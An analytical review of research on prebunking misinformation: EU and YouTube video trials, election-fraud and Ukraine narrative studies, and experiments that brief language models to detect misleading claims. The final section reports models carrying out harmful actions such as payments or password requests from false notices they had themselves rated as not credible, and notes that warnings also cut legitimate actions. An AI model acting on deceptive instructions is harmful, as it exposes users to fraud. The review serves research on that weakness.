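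The subtraction probably comes from the experiments on which they modelled the EU trial. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) tested five 90-second videos in six randomised studies with 6,464 Americans. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they agreed that a post contained a manipulation tactic, such as a false dichotomy. They should agree for manipulative posts and disagree for neutral ones, so subtracting the average rating for neutral posts from the average for manipulative posts measures discernment. The videos improved discernment by d = 0.28 to 0.68. The EU trial replaced the scale with a multiple-choice question, so the same subtraction penalised people for correctly judging that neutral posts were not manipulative.

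### The tactics it did not teach

The supplement to *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* gives the results for tactics that viewers had not been taught. The table shows the effects of the long videos compared with the control group, as Cohen's d. A negative figure in the third column means people correctly recognized fewer non-manipulative items.

| Video → untaught tactic | Naming it in manipulative items | Clearing innocent items | Overall naming accuracy | Discernment in ratings |
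|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scapegoating → decontextualisation | 0.21 | −0.23 | −0.02 | 0.04 |
| Scapegoating → discrediting | 0.14 | −0.15 | −0.03 | 0.04 |
| Decontextualisation → scapegoating | 0.14 | −0.16 | −0.02 | 0.10 |
| Decontextualisation → discrediting | 0.18 | −0.13 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Discrediting → scapegoating | 0.17 | −0.07 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Discrediting → decontextualisation | 0.16 | −0.16 | −0.01 | 0.02 |

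All the effects in the second and third columns are statistically significant. Viewers became better at naming tactics that their video had not mentioned, but they also attached more labels to innocent headlines. These changes almost cancelled out, and overall accuracy improved significantly in only one pairing, when viewers of the discrediting video were tested on scapegoating. The two tactics are similar in that both attack a person or group, but the scapegoating video did not significantly improve accuracy on discrediting.

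The article and its supplement report different results for transfer between tactics. In the article, Biddlestone and colleagues say that every video, long or short, improved technique discernment for both tactics it didn't teach, which would be 12 improvements out of 12. In the supplement, only two of the 12 effects are significant, and both are for scapegoating after a video about discrediting.

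Different scoring explains the contradiction. In the supplement, the control group's average technique discernment for scapegoating items is 0.47. That is about the average of the share of manipulative items in which people named the technique (0.45) and the share of innocent items they cleared (0.48). Subtracting the second share from the first would give −0.03. The article's claims reappear when the scores are calculated by subtraction. After the long scapegoating video, people named decontextualisation in 38% of manipulative items instead of 31%, and cleared 35% of innocent ones instead of 43%. Subtraction makes that a gain of 15 points, from −12 to 3, although people gave slightly fewer right answers overall.

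The figures therefore support the supplement. On the measure that gave the supplement's d of −0.02 for an untaught tactic, the effect for a taught tactic was already below 0.1, so there was little skill to transfer. The article's d of 0.38 for a taught tactic comes from a different measure, so comparing it with −0.02 does not show that a large effect vanished.

Suspicion carried over to untaught tactics more fully than skill at spotting manipulation. The long videos made people better at identifying manipulative items, but the average effect fell from 0.30 for the taught tactic to 0.17 for the untaught ones. They also made people worse at recognising innocent items, and that average effect barely shrank, from −0.17 to −0.15. In a separate analysis of scepticism, all six videos made people more inclined to pick some tactic whether or not the item was manipulative.

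Biddlestone and colleagues suggest that this backfire effect may come from unreliable measurement, because answers on the innocent items were only modestly consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha of 0.58 to 0.70, where 1 is perfect consistency). But those values are for the manipulativeness ratings, which showed no backfire on the taught tactics. The backfire occurred on the multiple-choice question, where consistency on innocent items was 0.75 to 0.77. People also cleared significantly fewer innocent items in 17 of the 18 combinations of video and tactic, and random error would be unlikely to push nearly every result in the same direction.

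Their other suggestions are more plausible. The decoys may have confused people because no video had explained them, or viewers may have become too vigilant and applied their new labels too widely.

Two flaws make the exact effect sizes uncertain. Participants who had watched a video on one tactic judged eight items on that tactic first, while the control group saw the three tactics in random order. Some of the difference on untaught tactics could therefore come from practice or fatigue. The second flaw is an error in the data for innocent discrediting items. The control group's share of right answers has a reported standard deviation of 0.88, but a share between 0 and 1 cannot have one much above 0.5. The overall accuracy scores have a plausible spread of about 0.25 and seem unaffected.

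### A detector on unfamiliar material

A classifier trained on scapegoating could fail in the same way on decontextualised photos. It might flag more misleading photos but also more honestly presented ones, as if the developer had only lowered its threshold.

The number of false alarms for each extra correct detection depends on the share of items that are innocent. The long scapegoating video raised correct naming of decontextualisation by 7 percentage points and false labels on innocent items by 8. Among 1,000 items, half of them manipulative, that is 35 more hits and 40 more false alarms. If only 10 of the 1,000 were manipulative, there would be about one more hit and 79 more false alarms. A classifier with a fixed threshold would keep the same detection and false-alarm rates when manipulation is this rare, but people might respond differently.

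The results for manipulativeness ratings were more favourable. Discernment improved significantly in three of the six pairings (d between 0.08 and 0.10), and in two of those three, people judged both manipulative and innocent items better. Viewers of the decontextualisation video rated manipulative scapegoating items as more manipulative than the control group did (d = 0.08) and innocent ones as slightly less so (d = −0.05). The article reverses the direction of the result for innocent items, but the averages in the supplement (3.76 for viewers, 3.85 for the control group) confirm that viewers found them less manipulative. The gap between ratings of the two kinds of item widened from 0.64 to 0.86 points on the seven-point scale.

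Yet the same viewers were less likely to choose "None of the above" for innocent scapegoating items, even though they rated those headlines as, if anything, less manipulative. After a lesson on spotting tactics, the multiple-choice question may have felt like a quiz, where "None of the above" can seem like a failure to find the answer. A rating scale puts less pressure on people, because someone with a slight doubt can move from 3 to 4 without naming a specific tactic.

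The multiple-choice score is also harsher because a person gets credit for a manipulative item only by choosing the right tactic, while choosing any of the three tactics for an innocent item counts as an error. Someone who labels the misleading protest photo an "Appeal to conflict" has noticed that something is wrong but gets no credit. The ratings give credit for noticing manipulation even if the person can't name the tactic. They are therefore better evidence of whether people can sense an unfamiliar kind of manipulation, and they suggest that a video can help a little.

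A classifier that blocks requests, however, has to make a yes-or-no decision, as participants did when they chose between a label and "None of the above". A monitoring system that ranks accounts for human review can use small differences in scores, which are more like the participants' ratings. A weak ability to generalise may therefore be useful for ranking accounts but far too weak for blocking requests.

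The evidence for transfer in ratings consists of differences between averages, which the critics of *Bad News* consider a poor measure of discernment. In an exploratory analysis of individual answers, the long videos improved ratings in all six pairings, by 0.05 to 0.14 points. However, the statistics suggest that the model treated about 100,000 answers as independent, although each person gave several. That would make small effects look more certain than they are.

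An earlier study also found that these videos can make viewers rate innocent posts as more manipulative. *Tune in to the prebunking network!* (Biddlestone, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) tested three videos on about 1,600 people in Britain and three others on about 1,600 in the United States. A video about fake experts had this effect on innocent posts from the sets on polarisation (d = 0.28) and conspiracy theories (d = 0.22), neither of which it had covered. A video about moving the goalposts, or repeatedly changing what would count as proof, had the same effect on innocent posts in its own set (d = 0.19).

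Transfer in that study was also erratic. Discernment improved significantly for the tactic a video taught in only two of six cases, and for a tactic it didn't teach in five of 12. The video on whataboutism (deflecting criticism by pointing to someone else's misdeeds) helped people judge posts about moving goalposts, but the video on moving goalposts did not. If people had learned a general skill at spotting manipulation, they should have improved at least as reliably on the tactic they were taught. Differences between the videos and between the few posts in each set probably explain much of this pattern.

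Results in the EU trial were also inconsistent across countries. The long scapegoating video significantly improved discernment in ratings only in Germany and Flemish-speaking Belgium, and in Lithuania it made people significantly worse at naming the technique. Even the largest surveys, with about 2,900 people each, could reliably detect only effects of d = 0.14 or more, which is larger than the average effect on ratings. Which countries showed a significant effect is therefore mostly due to chance.

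### What the YouTube surveys could not detect

Both video projects also measured results on YouTube, where the advertising survey allowed one question per viewer. In 2022, Roozenbeek and colleagues showed two of their videos as advertisements and collected 22,632 answers from viewers and a control group. Viewers were about 5% better than the control group at identifying the technique in a headline, slightly less than the smallest effect the researchers had decided beforehand to count as meaningful. All the headlines were manipulative, so viewers who had only become more suspicious of headlines in general would also have appeared to improve.

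The 2024 election campaign reached over 120 million people on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. Moonshot asked 304,565 YouTube viewers in four countries about the technique in a headline, and found an average improvement of 1.53% over control groups. It concluded that at least 1.5 million people got better at recognising manipulation, and that the videos did not make viewers distrust accurate information. It based the second conclusion on the later trial, in which the total number of right answers to the multiple-choice questions increased.

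In the trial, that total rose even though people mislabelled more non-manipulative headlines. The long scapegoating and decontextualisation videos raised correct naming of their own tactics by 13 and 11 percentage points, but each reduced by 7 points the share of non-manipulative headlines that people correctly recognised as such. If the same ratio held on YouTube, for every two viewers who learned to name one of these tactics in a manipulative headline, about one other would have started to see a tactic in a non-manipulative one.

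## Prebunking specific narratives: refugees, the war in Ukraine and election fraud

Unlike the videos in the 12-country trial, some prebunks counter a specific narrative, such as that fraud decides elections or that Ukrainian refugees are dangerous. Harjani and colleagues expect this to weaken many claims at once. If they are right, people who read a rebuttal of a few claims should also doubt others in the same narrative. To test this, researchers must ask participants about claims or beliefs that the prebunk did not mention, but in many trials they ask only about the claims that participants have just seen refuted.

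### Election fraud in the United States and Brazil

Carey, Fogarty and colleagues (2025), in *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility*, ran three survey experiments. All three measured wider beliefs, and two also measured belief in specific claims. The first involved 3,772 Americans in the weeks before the 2022 midterm elections. One group read an introduction titled "Beware of False Rumors You May Hear about the 2022 Election" and four short articles, adapted from the website of the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The articles explained how officials protect postal ballots and drop boxes, certify voting machines and keep voter rolls up to date. Each opened with a warning that politically motivated groups were trying to mislead voters. A second group read about Republican judges and officials who had rejected Donald Trump's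 claims of fraud in 2020, and a control group read about subjects such as sauces and hiking.

The prebunk was about 2022, but it also changed beliefs about 2020. In the control group, 71.8% said Joe Biden was definitely or probably the rightful winner, compared with 75.4% of those who read the prebunk. Among Republicans, the share rose from 32.5% to 38.5%. Readers also had more confidence in both vote counts and thought fraud had been less common in 2020, although they did not significantly lower their estimates of how many House seats fraud had decided. The four articles explained voting procedures, not who had won in 2020, so this is fairly good evidence that refuting some claims in a narrative can weaken belief in another. But addressing the claim directly worked better. Among Republicans who read about their own party's judges and officials, 43.8% accepted Biden's victory.

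The second experiment, with 2,949 Brazilians, took place in February 2023, about seven weeks after supporters of the defeated president, Jair Bolsonaro, stormed Congress. The articles came from Brazil's Superior Electoral Court and covered software reviews, hackers, poll workers and audits. The prebunk improved all nine outcomes, from judgements of specific statements to confidence in the 2026 election. For the third experiment, in January 2023, Carey and colleagues returned to 2,030 members of the American panel. They used articles about different myths and left out the introduction and forewarning for some readers.

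| Share of respondents | Control | Prebunk with forewarning | Prebunk without forewarning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil: confident in the 2022 election | 56.6% | 63.4% | not tested |
| Brazil: believe the false statements | 29.4% | 23.6% | not tested |
| US, January 2023: confident in the 2022 election | 86.8% | 87.1% | 86.8% |
| US, January 2023: confident in the 2024 election | 84.5% | 86.4% | 85.5% |
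| US, January 2023: believe the false statements | 19.5% | 12.3% | 10.6% |

The false statements closely matched the rumours that the articles refuted, so those rows show what people learned about claims they had already read about. The rows on confidence come closer to measuring belief in the narrative itself. In Brazil, belief in the false statements and confidence changed by similar amounts. In the third experiment, belief in the false statements fell by more than a third with the forewarning and by almost half without it, while the share of people with confidence in the 2022 election hardly changed. Confidence had little room to rise, partly explaining this result, because 54% of participants had already expressed the highest possible confidence before they read anything. But the result also shows that people can stop believing a rumour about ballots without trusting the count more.

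Refuting claims about a single election seems to do even less for the wider narrative. Carey, Chun and colleagues (2024), in *The Narrow Reach of Targeted Corrections*, debunked fraud claims about the 2022 race for governor of Arizona, using the same American panel in December 2022. They found no effect on broader beliefs about election integrity. They point to other research in which corrections about existing policy, such as how officials secure elections, worked better than corrections about outcomes, such as who won. This makes sense, since a fact about how officials check postal ballots can help rebut rumours about many elections rather than just one.

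The amount of information may matter too. The 2026 preprint *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans' Beliefs in Election Integrity* describes an intensive, fact-based training that, as the title indicates, produced a large and lasting change. The training's developers contrast it with the brief corrections that researchers usually test.

Claim-level prebunks may also become easy enough to produce that they can keep up with new rumours. In *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (2024), researchers gave a language model a fixed prompt and official information about election security, and had it write prebunks against five common myths about the 2024 US election. The effects lasted at least a week. The researchers describe the rumours as previously unseen, meaning unseen by the AI. Readers still got a prebunk written for the specific rumour,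 so the result does not show that they became resistant to others. The method also depends on reliable official information, and Carey and colleagues note that CISA no longer helps states respond to election misinformation.

### Facts or warnings?

The third experiment also tested whether the forewarning motivates people to resist misinformation, as inoculation theory assumes. The prebunk significantly improved five of six measures of confidence and perceived fraud without the forewarning, but none with it. Carey and colleagues concluded that the prebunk worked by giving people new facts. In the Lucy Family Institute's press release, *‘Prebunking’ false election claims may boost trust in elections*, co-author Brian Fogarty suggests that people who hear they might be misled can become more sceptical of the message itself.

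The evidence that forewarnings do harm is weaker than the contrast between five and none suggests. When the researchers compared the two versions directly, they found a significant difference on only one of the six measures. The confidence percentages in the table are slightly better with the forewarning than without it. The evidence of harm is stronger for Republicans' belief in the false statements, which fell from 41.3% to 24.4% with the forewarning and to 19.7% without it. But that comparison was exploratory, and both versions clearly helped.

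In summer 2023, researchers recruited 525 Czech police officers and 93 Czech soldiers for a survey experiment testing a warning that contained no refutation. One group saw a meme warning that seemingly legitimate newspaper articles may contain misinformation spread by Russian actors. Another saw a patriotic meme about getting through the 2022 energy crisis together, and the control group saw no meme. Everyone then read a Facebook post about the energy crisis and rated how much they believed four false or misleading claims from it. On a scale from 0 to 1, average belief was 0.271 after the warning, 0.265 after the patriotic meme and 0.269 in the control group.

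The warning did not refute any particular claim, so participants had to apply it to material it had not covered, and it did not help them. That fits the idea that facts matter more than warnings, but the experiment is a poor test of narrative-level prebunking because the meme did not explain what was wrong with any storyline. With about 200 people per group, the researchers could also have missed an effect as small as those in the EU video trial. The officers already rejected most of the claims, so they had little room to improve.

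### Refugees and responsibility for the war

Google Jigsaw tested narrative prebunks on a much larger scale in autumn 2022. According to Jigsaw's *Defanging Disinformation Campaigns in Central & Eastern Europe*, it made six videos for Poland, Czechia and Slovakia after consulting local experts about emerging disinformation. The videos addressed two narratives about Ukrainian refugees: that they were to blame for the rising cost of living, and that they were violent. The campaign reached nearly a quarter of Poles and a third of Czechs and Slovaks within two weeks.

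Jigsaw then surveyed viewers and compared them with people who had not seen the videos. Cybersecurity Help's *Google’s prebunking study shows a rise in users capable of spotting disinformation* reports an 8% increase in the share who correctly identified false claims, with results varying between countries, videos and survey questions. Google Jigsaw instead describes the outcome as a better ability to discern disinformation tactics. A viewer could learn to recognise scapegoating from the video about living costs without becoming more sceptical of a new rumour about refugees and housing. Neither account reports whether the survey used new claims or what viewers thought of refugees afterwards. The campaign therefore shows that advertisers can deliver a prebunk to millions of people, but not that the videos weakened either narrative.

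*Identity is key, but Inoculation helps* (Ziemer, Schmid and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment that tested an inoculation against typical pro-Russian narratives about the war in Ukraine. The participants were 303 people in Germany with a Russian migration background and 294 without one. Those who had a Russian identity or used Russian media were more susceptible to the disinformation. The inoculation made people better at recognising it and less likely to find it credible. It also changed their wider views, leading them to hold Russia more responsible for the war and to feel more solidarity with Ukraine.

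Russian identity did not significantly reduce the effect on susceptibility, but with about 300 people in each sample, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between the samples. The abstract gives the direction of the effects but not their size, and does not specify whether participants judged new claims or ones that the inoculation had already refuted. The change in solidarity is the more interesting result for narratives, because solidarity is a political attitude and not a claim that a prebunk can refute.

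### Before or after the claim

A prebunk's effect has to last until people encounter the misinformation. In *Timing Matters* (2026), Lorko, Čavojová and colleagues compared prebunking with debunking, which means refuting a claim after people have encountered it. They ran one laboratory and three online experiments with 3,066 participants in total. Some of the experiments concerned the Russo-Ukrainian war, but 1,266 of the participants judged statements about politics, climate and health instead.

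Priesol, Jalakšová and colleagues, members of the same team, describe one of the war experiments in a commentary for Slovakia's Institute for Financial Policy. The 655 participants, from a representative Slovak sample, rated their trust in claims taken from disinformation websites. Some read factual refutations after rating the claims (debunking), and others read them before (prebunking). Everyone rated the claims two weeks later. By then, debunking had reduced trust by up to 6.1 percentage points. Prebunking had reduced it by 4.5 points among people who had also rated the claims immediately after reading the refutations, but had no effect on those rating them for the first time.

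These prebunks targeted individual claims and were tested on those same claims, which is the easiest test a prebunk can face. They still failed unless people had immediately connected the refutation with the claim by rating it. Few people who see a prebunk outside an experiment do such an exercise. Some effects in the first American election experiment lasted for weeks, but its participants had answered questions about fraud straight after reading, which may have helped them remember.

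However, Priesol and colleagues found that debunking also made people more sceptical of true statements, while prebunking did not. Gehle et al. found a similar side effect among 1,275 participants in Germany. Corrections made them better at telling true statements from false ones, but also more inclined to call statements about the Ukraine war false in general. The study found no such shift for statements about migration. Democratic Erosion's *Correcting U.S. Election Misinformation* (2024), a review of nine kinds of intervention, concludes that corrections do not make people distrust truthful information about American elections. The side effect may therefore depend on the topic, but a single test on one topic is not enough to rule it out.

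### When claims change but views do not

Porter, Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting misinformation about the Russia-Ukraine War reduces false beliefs*, asked whether correcting false claims would also change people's views of the war. In late 2022 they ran simultaneous experiments with 3,946 people in Belarus, Estonia, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine. Each participant rated three false pro-Russian claims, which differed by country, and read genuine fact-checks of none, some or all of them. One claim used in Ukraine was that the Pentagon had acknowledged 46 US-funded biolabs there.

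On average, a fact-check reduced agreement with the claim it addressed by 0.21 points on a five-point scale. Most of the evidence came from Russia and Ukraine, and without the Ukrainian sample the estimate would have been 43% smaller. But the fact-checks did not measurably change how much people supported either side, or how they felt about Putin, Zelensky or the two countries. Reading three fact-checks did not change these attitudes any more than reading one.

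One explanation is that correcting individual claims leaves the broader narrative intact. Someone who learns that the Pentagon never made the statement about biolabs may still believe that Ukraine is committing genocide in the Donbas and that the West started the war. So many other claims support the narrative that refuting one or even three may not change the person's overall view. Porter and colleagues suggest that claims belonging to broader narratives may also be harder to dislodge than isolated falsehoods such as casualty figures, though they call this speculation. If this explanation is right, a prebunk that refutes the narrative itself should change views more than a few fact-checks do.

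But people's views may not rest on these claims. They may support a side because of their nationality, their family or their trust in a government, and then accept whatever claims fit. Refuting the claims would make them better informed without giving them a reason to switch sides. A prebunk of the whole narrative could fail in the same way.

Research in other settings offers some support for this second explanation. Coppock et al. (2023) ran eight panel experiments during the 2020 US election campaign and found that fact-checks reliably made beliefs more accurate but had minuscule effects on attitudes. *Beliefs in Misinformation About COVID-19 and the Russian Invasion of Ukraine*, a survey of 1,623 Czechs, found that belief in misinformation about the pandemic correlated with belief in misinformation about the war (ρ = 0.57, where 1 would be a perfect match in rank order). The two subjects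 have little to do with each other, so a common source, such as distrust of institutions, is more plausible than people reasoning from one to the other. *Justifying an invasion* found that in 19 countries, a conspiratorial outlook predicted belief in Russia's justifications for the war more consistently than people's media diets did. But surveys like these can't establish what causes what.

In Germany, by contrast, refuting pro-Russian narratives did increase solidarity with Ukraine. The change in blaming Russia for the war is less surprising, because that view is almost the direct opposite of the narratives that the inoculation refuted. The results may also differ from those of the five-country experiments because participants in Germany were much further from the fighting. Porter and colleagues add that Russians may have been afraid to reveal a change of view about the war, even if they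 felt safe correcting a factual belief.

It's also possible that attitudes changed too little for the researchers to detect. Suppose each one-point fall in belief in a claim reduces support for Russia by a fifth of a point. Three fact-checks would then lower support by about 0.13 points on a five-point scale (3 × 0.21 × 0.2). An effect that small would be hard to detect in a single country, with an average of about 790 participants split into four groups that received different numbers of fact-checks. The null result rules out large changes in attitude, but it doesn't show which of the two explanations is correct.

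A better test would randomly assign people to read refutations of individual claims or a refutation of the narrative, with equally long texts and the same timing. Researchers would then ask both groups about new claims within the narrative, true statements that support the same side, and their wider political views. None of the trials in this section made that comparison. The closest, *Investigating the role of source and source trust in prebunks and debunks* (Bruns, Dessart and colleagues, 2024), compared prebunks with debunks of misinformation about climate change and COVID-19 vaccines in four EU countries. Global Plant Council's *Misinformation and disinformation* reports that debunking had a slight advantage, perhaps because the debunks refuted specific content with evidence while the prebunks only warned about common misleading strategies. But the two also differed in timing, and neither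 was a prebunk of a narrative.

The two explanations have different implications for an AI developer. If false claims sustain a political view, blocking a whole narrative might prevent some deception. If people hold the view for other reasons, many would still want to argue for it after giving up the false claims, and a narrative-level safeguard would hinder them.

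## Teaching misinformation strategies to people and to language models

The case for teaching techniques assumes that they outlast individual claims. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often fact-checked claims recur by comparing the wording of 5,090 English-language claims from 2024 with 4,298 from 2023. Depending on the topic, only 1% to 5% of the 2024 claims had even a loosely similar predecessor. The forms of the claims were more stable than the claims themselves: seven of the ten forms listed in the paper, such as a quotation attributed to someone or footage that supposedly shows an event, were about equally common in both years, though all ten together accounted for only 28% of the 2024 claims. The comparison of wording would miss a storyline that returned in different words, so it is evidence against relying on lists of claims but not against targeting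 narratives.

In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) taught persuasion strategies to people and language models and had both judge the same kind of claims.

### Thirteen strategies and a reminder

Guo and colleagues started with 214,646 claims in 51 languages that professional fact-checkers had examined. GPT-4o labelled the persuasion tactics in each claim, and two researchers condensed the labels into 48 strategies, most of which they sorted into 13 groups. Appeals to authority and to emotion each appeared in about 65% of claims. Other groups include fear, social proof (suggesting that many people already believe something) and hiding information, such as by leaving out context. Conspiracy theories, fear and fabricated information appeared together more often than chance would predict.

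Fact-checkers had rated only 4.3% of the collection true, so these figures do not show that the strategies are more common in false claims than in true ones. An accurate news report that quotes a minister also appeals to authority. The researchers therefore wrote a "decoupling instruction", a reminder that a persuasion strategy shows how someone communicates a claim, not whether it is true.

The study compared five conditions: no briefing, the decoupling instruction alone, an accuracy prompt (a reminder to ask whether each claim is accurate), strategy knowledge alone, and a full briefing that combined strategy knowledge with the decoupling instruction. In the two strategy conditions, people read about the 13 groups and practised on three claims with feedback, while models read about the same groups and had to name the strategies in each claim before rating it. Models also received a longer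 decoupling instruction, which told them to judge plausibility separately from style and to be sceptical only of claims that were both full of strategies and implausible. The briefings for people and models were therefore only roughly equivalent.

In July 2026, 851 US adults began the experiment, and the analysis includes 749 of them. Each rated how believable 20 claims were on a scale from 1 to 7. The claims concerned eight events or topics, such as the Paris Olympics and the collapse of a bridge in Baltimore. GPT-4o wrote all the false claims. The models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated all 40 true and 240 false claims while answering as 50 different Americans.

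### What the briefings changed

Each cell in the table gives the average belief in true claims, the average belief in false claims, and the AUC. For models, the figures include only those false claims that the model had reported having no factual basis to judge.

| Briefing | People | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.08 / 3.03 / 0.76 | 4.03 / 3.75 / 0.60 | 5.26 / 4.38 / 0.68 |
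| Decoupling instruction | 5.08 / 3.12 / 0.76 | 4.19 / 3.78 / 0.63 | 5.45 / 4.17 / 0.74 |
| Accuracy prompt | 5.09 / 2.92 / 0.78 | 3.89 / 3.65 / 0.59 | 5.11 / 3.95 / 0.70 |
| Strategy knowledge | 5.09 / 2.94 / 0.79 | 4.20 / 2.90 / 0.77 | 4.82 / 4.38 / 0.60 |
| Full briefing | 5.08 / 2.80 / 0.80 | 4.69 / 3.03 / 0.78 | 5.40 / 3.44 / 0.81 |

Belief in true claims was nearly the same in all five groups, and the data rule out a change of more than about 0.2 standard deviations in either direction. Belief in false claims fell by 0.23 points with the full briefing. The main outcome, the gap between average belief in true claims and average belief in false claims, grew by the same amount (d = 0.15), but this was not statistically significant. The rise in AUC was just significant (p = 0.047), but it was not significant when the sample included three more people, who had entered through a leaked survey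 link (p = 0.20).

The evidence for the briefing is stronger on unfamiliar topics. The gap grew by 0.42 points on those topics and by 0.04 on familiar ones, and a preregistered test found that the briefings' effects depended on familiarity. This is plausible, since someone who knows the facts has little need for stylistic clues. But the 95% interval for the 0.42-point increase is 0.03 to 0.80, and participants rated their familiarity only after the briefing. Also, 15% of people dropped out of the strategy groups, compared with 8% of the others, so those who finished may have been more motivated.

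GPT-4o-mini gained much more, with strategy knowledge alone raising its AUC from 0.60 to 0.77. Adding the decoupling instruction made it rate true claims as more believable but hardly changed the AUC, so the instruction mostly affected how the model used the scale rather than how well it told true claims from false ones. Higham and colleagues drew the same distinction for the *Bad News* game.

Gemini got worse at telling true claims from false ones when it received strategy knowledge without the reminder. Its average belief rating fell by 0.44 points for true claims and stayed the same for false ones, and its AUC dropped from 0.68 to 0.60. With the reminder, the same knowledge raised the AUC to 0.81. Adding a list of manipulation techniques to a classifier's instructions could therefore improve one model and make another rate accurate text as less believable.

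The test also favoured the briefing. GPT-4o wrote 192 of the 240 false claims from prompts that included the playbook's strategies, while the true claims were mostly dry facts, such as the length of the Olympic boat parade or the theme of the 2024 World Economic Forum. A reader or model could score well by distrusting anything that sounded persuasive, much as players of *Bad News* could easily answer correctly about Trump's border wall. The experiment tested new claims that used familiar strategies, but it barely tested whether the briefing makes people doubt true claims that are frightening or emotional, as true claims in political campaigns often are. Guo and colleagues also caution that the results may not extend to falsehoods written by people.

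### Recognising an example or learning from it

Kanaan and colleagues gave models examples of misleading text instead of a list of strategies. Each prebunk followed inoculation theory by combining a warning with examples, and some versions added a refutation. Three models then rated the credibility of 250 genuine items and 250 items that other models had written when asked for misleading narratives. The examples were separate from the test items in most conditions, but in one condition they were deliberately near-copies of some test items. This makes it possible to estimate how much of an apparent gain comes only from recognizing text similar to the examples.

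The table shows the gap between average ratings of genuine and generated items, on a seven-point scale.

| Model | No prebunk | Warning only | Separate examples | Overlapping examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 1.03 |

Examples that overlapped with the test items widened the gap by 0.23 points for LLaMA and 0.41 for GPT-OSS. Separate examples widened it by only 0.06 and 0.19, so more than half of the gain disappeared when the models had to judge items they had not seen. The remaining gain was probably not transfer from the examples, because a warning without examples worked at least as well. Examples about a different topic did no worse than examples about the right one, which also suggests that the models learned little from the examples' content.

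Separate examples lowered Gemma's AUC from 0.76 to 0.68, whereas the warning alone raised it to 0.82. Its average rating of genuine information fell from 6.55 to 6.19, but an unrelated message lowered it almost as much, to 6.25, so part of that drop came from adding text to the prompt, regardless of topic. When the examples were claims taken from fact-checkers, Gemma's AUC instead rose to 0.83.

These figures need careful interpretation because the "misleading" items were mostly not false. Two annotators checked 150 of the generated texts and found 114 true, 28 unverifiable, 8 misleading and none verifiably false. One text that the researchers used as an example of misinformation was about transit agencies adding buses to polling places on election day. A model that rates such items lower has not detected a falsehood, and may have learned from the overlapping examples to doubt accurate statements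 that resembled something labelled as misleading. A filter built from badly chosen examples would block accurate text in the same way.

### Asking what the author wants

Strategies describe how a text persuades. Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues (2026) had models consider a text's purpose in *MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection*. They treat malicious intent as a generalisation of narrative, the broader goal that leads an author to choose one storyline over another. For example, the narrative that support for Ukraine is futile could serve the goal of weakening international alliances.

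With help from professional fact-checkers, they built MALINT, a dataset of 1,600 English news articles, 584 of them disinformation. Annotators could assign five intents to each piece of disinformation:

- undermining the credibility of public institutions
- changing political views
- undermining international organisations and alliances
- promoting social stereotypes or antagonisms
- promoting anti-scientific views

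Modzelewski and colleagues detect disinformation in two steps, a method they call intent-based inoculation. They first give a model a text and descriptions of the five intents, and prompt it to identify which are present and explain why. They then give it the text again, with its own analysis and a warning that the text may hide malicious intent, and prompt it to classify whether the text is disinformation. They compared this method with three ordinary ways of prompting on five models.

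They measured success with F1, which combines precision with the share of disinformation the model catches, and is 1 for a perfect detector. Across five English datasets, average F1 rose from 0.72 to 0.78, a relative gain of 9%. The gain was about as large for articles published after the models' training data ended (0.79 to 0.85). But new articles can repeat old storylines, so this result is better evidence about new claims than about new narratives. On short posts, which gave the models less to analyse, F1 rose only from 0.69 to 0.72. On one set of tweets about COVID-19, Llama 3.3 did worse with all three prompts.

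F1 improved by an average of 20% across German, Spanish, Estonian, French, Polish and Russian, and rose from 0.72 to 0.89 in Estonian. The disinformation in those languages came from a collection of pro-Kremlin propaganda, which often attacks the EU and NATO and so fits the intent categories well.

F1 can rise even when a detector wrongly flags many more legitimate articles, and the study does not report false alarms separately. In a set of 1,000 articles, 300 of them disinformation, a detector that catches 180 and wrongly flags 30 legitimate articles has an F1 of 0.71. One that catches 270 but wrongly flags 120 has an F1 of 0.78. This increase is roughly the average improvement in English, but the share of legitimate articles wrongly flagged has gone from 4% to 17%. Disinformation also made up 21% to 55% of the test sets, far more than a chatbot developer would expect among its users' requests.

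The intent categories create a further risk for political speech. Modzelewski and colleagues describe "changing political views" as strengthening one side of a dispute and stirring resentment against the others, which many politicians do openly. The best of 12 models reached an F1 of only 0.50 at identifying this intent. The researchers assume that credible articles have no malicious intent, so annotators looked for it only in disinformation. The dataset therefore has no category for an honest article with the same political goal, such as an accurate one that argues for leaving the EU.

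It is also unclear how much the intent analysis itself contributed. Llama 3.3 detected disinformation better among articles where it was wrong about the intent to undermine institutions (F1 of 0.94) than among those where it was right (0.84). The two groups contain different articles, so the comparison is rough. But the warning or the extra round of analysis, neither of which was in the ordinary prompts, may have helped whether or not the model got the intent right.

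### Judging a text, acting on it and writing it

A model that judges text well may still not act on its judgement. Kanaan and colleagues wrote a separate set of 196 false notices that requested passwords or payments, or gave wrong dates, places or procedures. Five models rated each notice, and then a user asked the models to follow it using simulated tools such as a payment system. Even when a model had rated a notice 3 or lower out of 7, it carried out the harmful action in 27% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. Without the rating step, the rate of harmful actions was 15 percentage points higher on average. A warning reduced harmful actions in four of the five models, but it also reduced legitimate ones. With the warning, Gemini 3.6 Flash carried out 7% of harmful requests instead of 29%, and 48% of legitimate requests instead of 89%.

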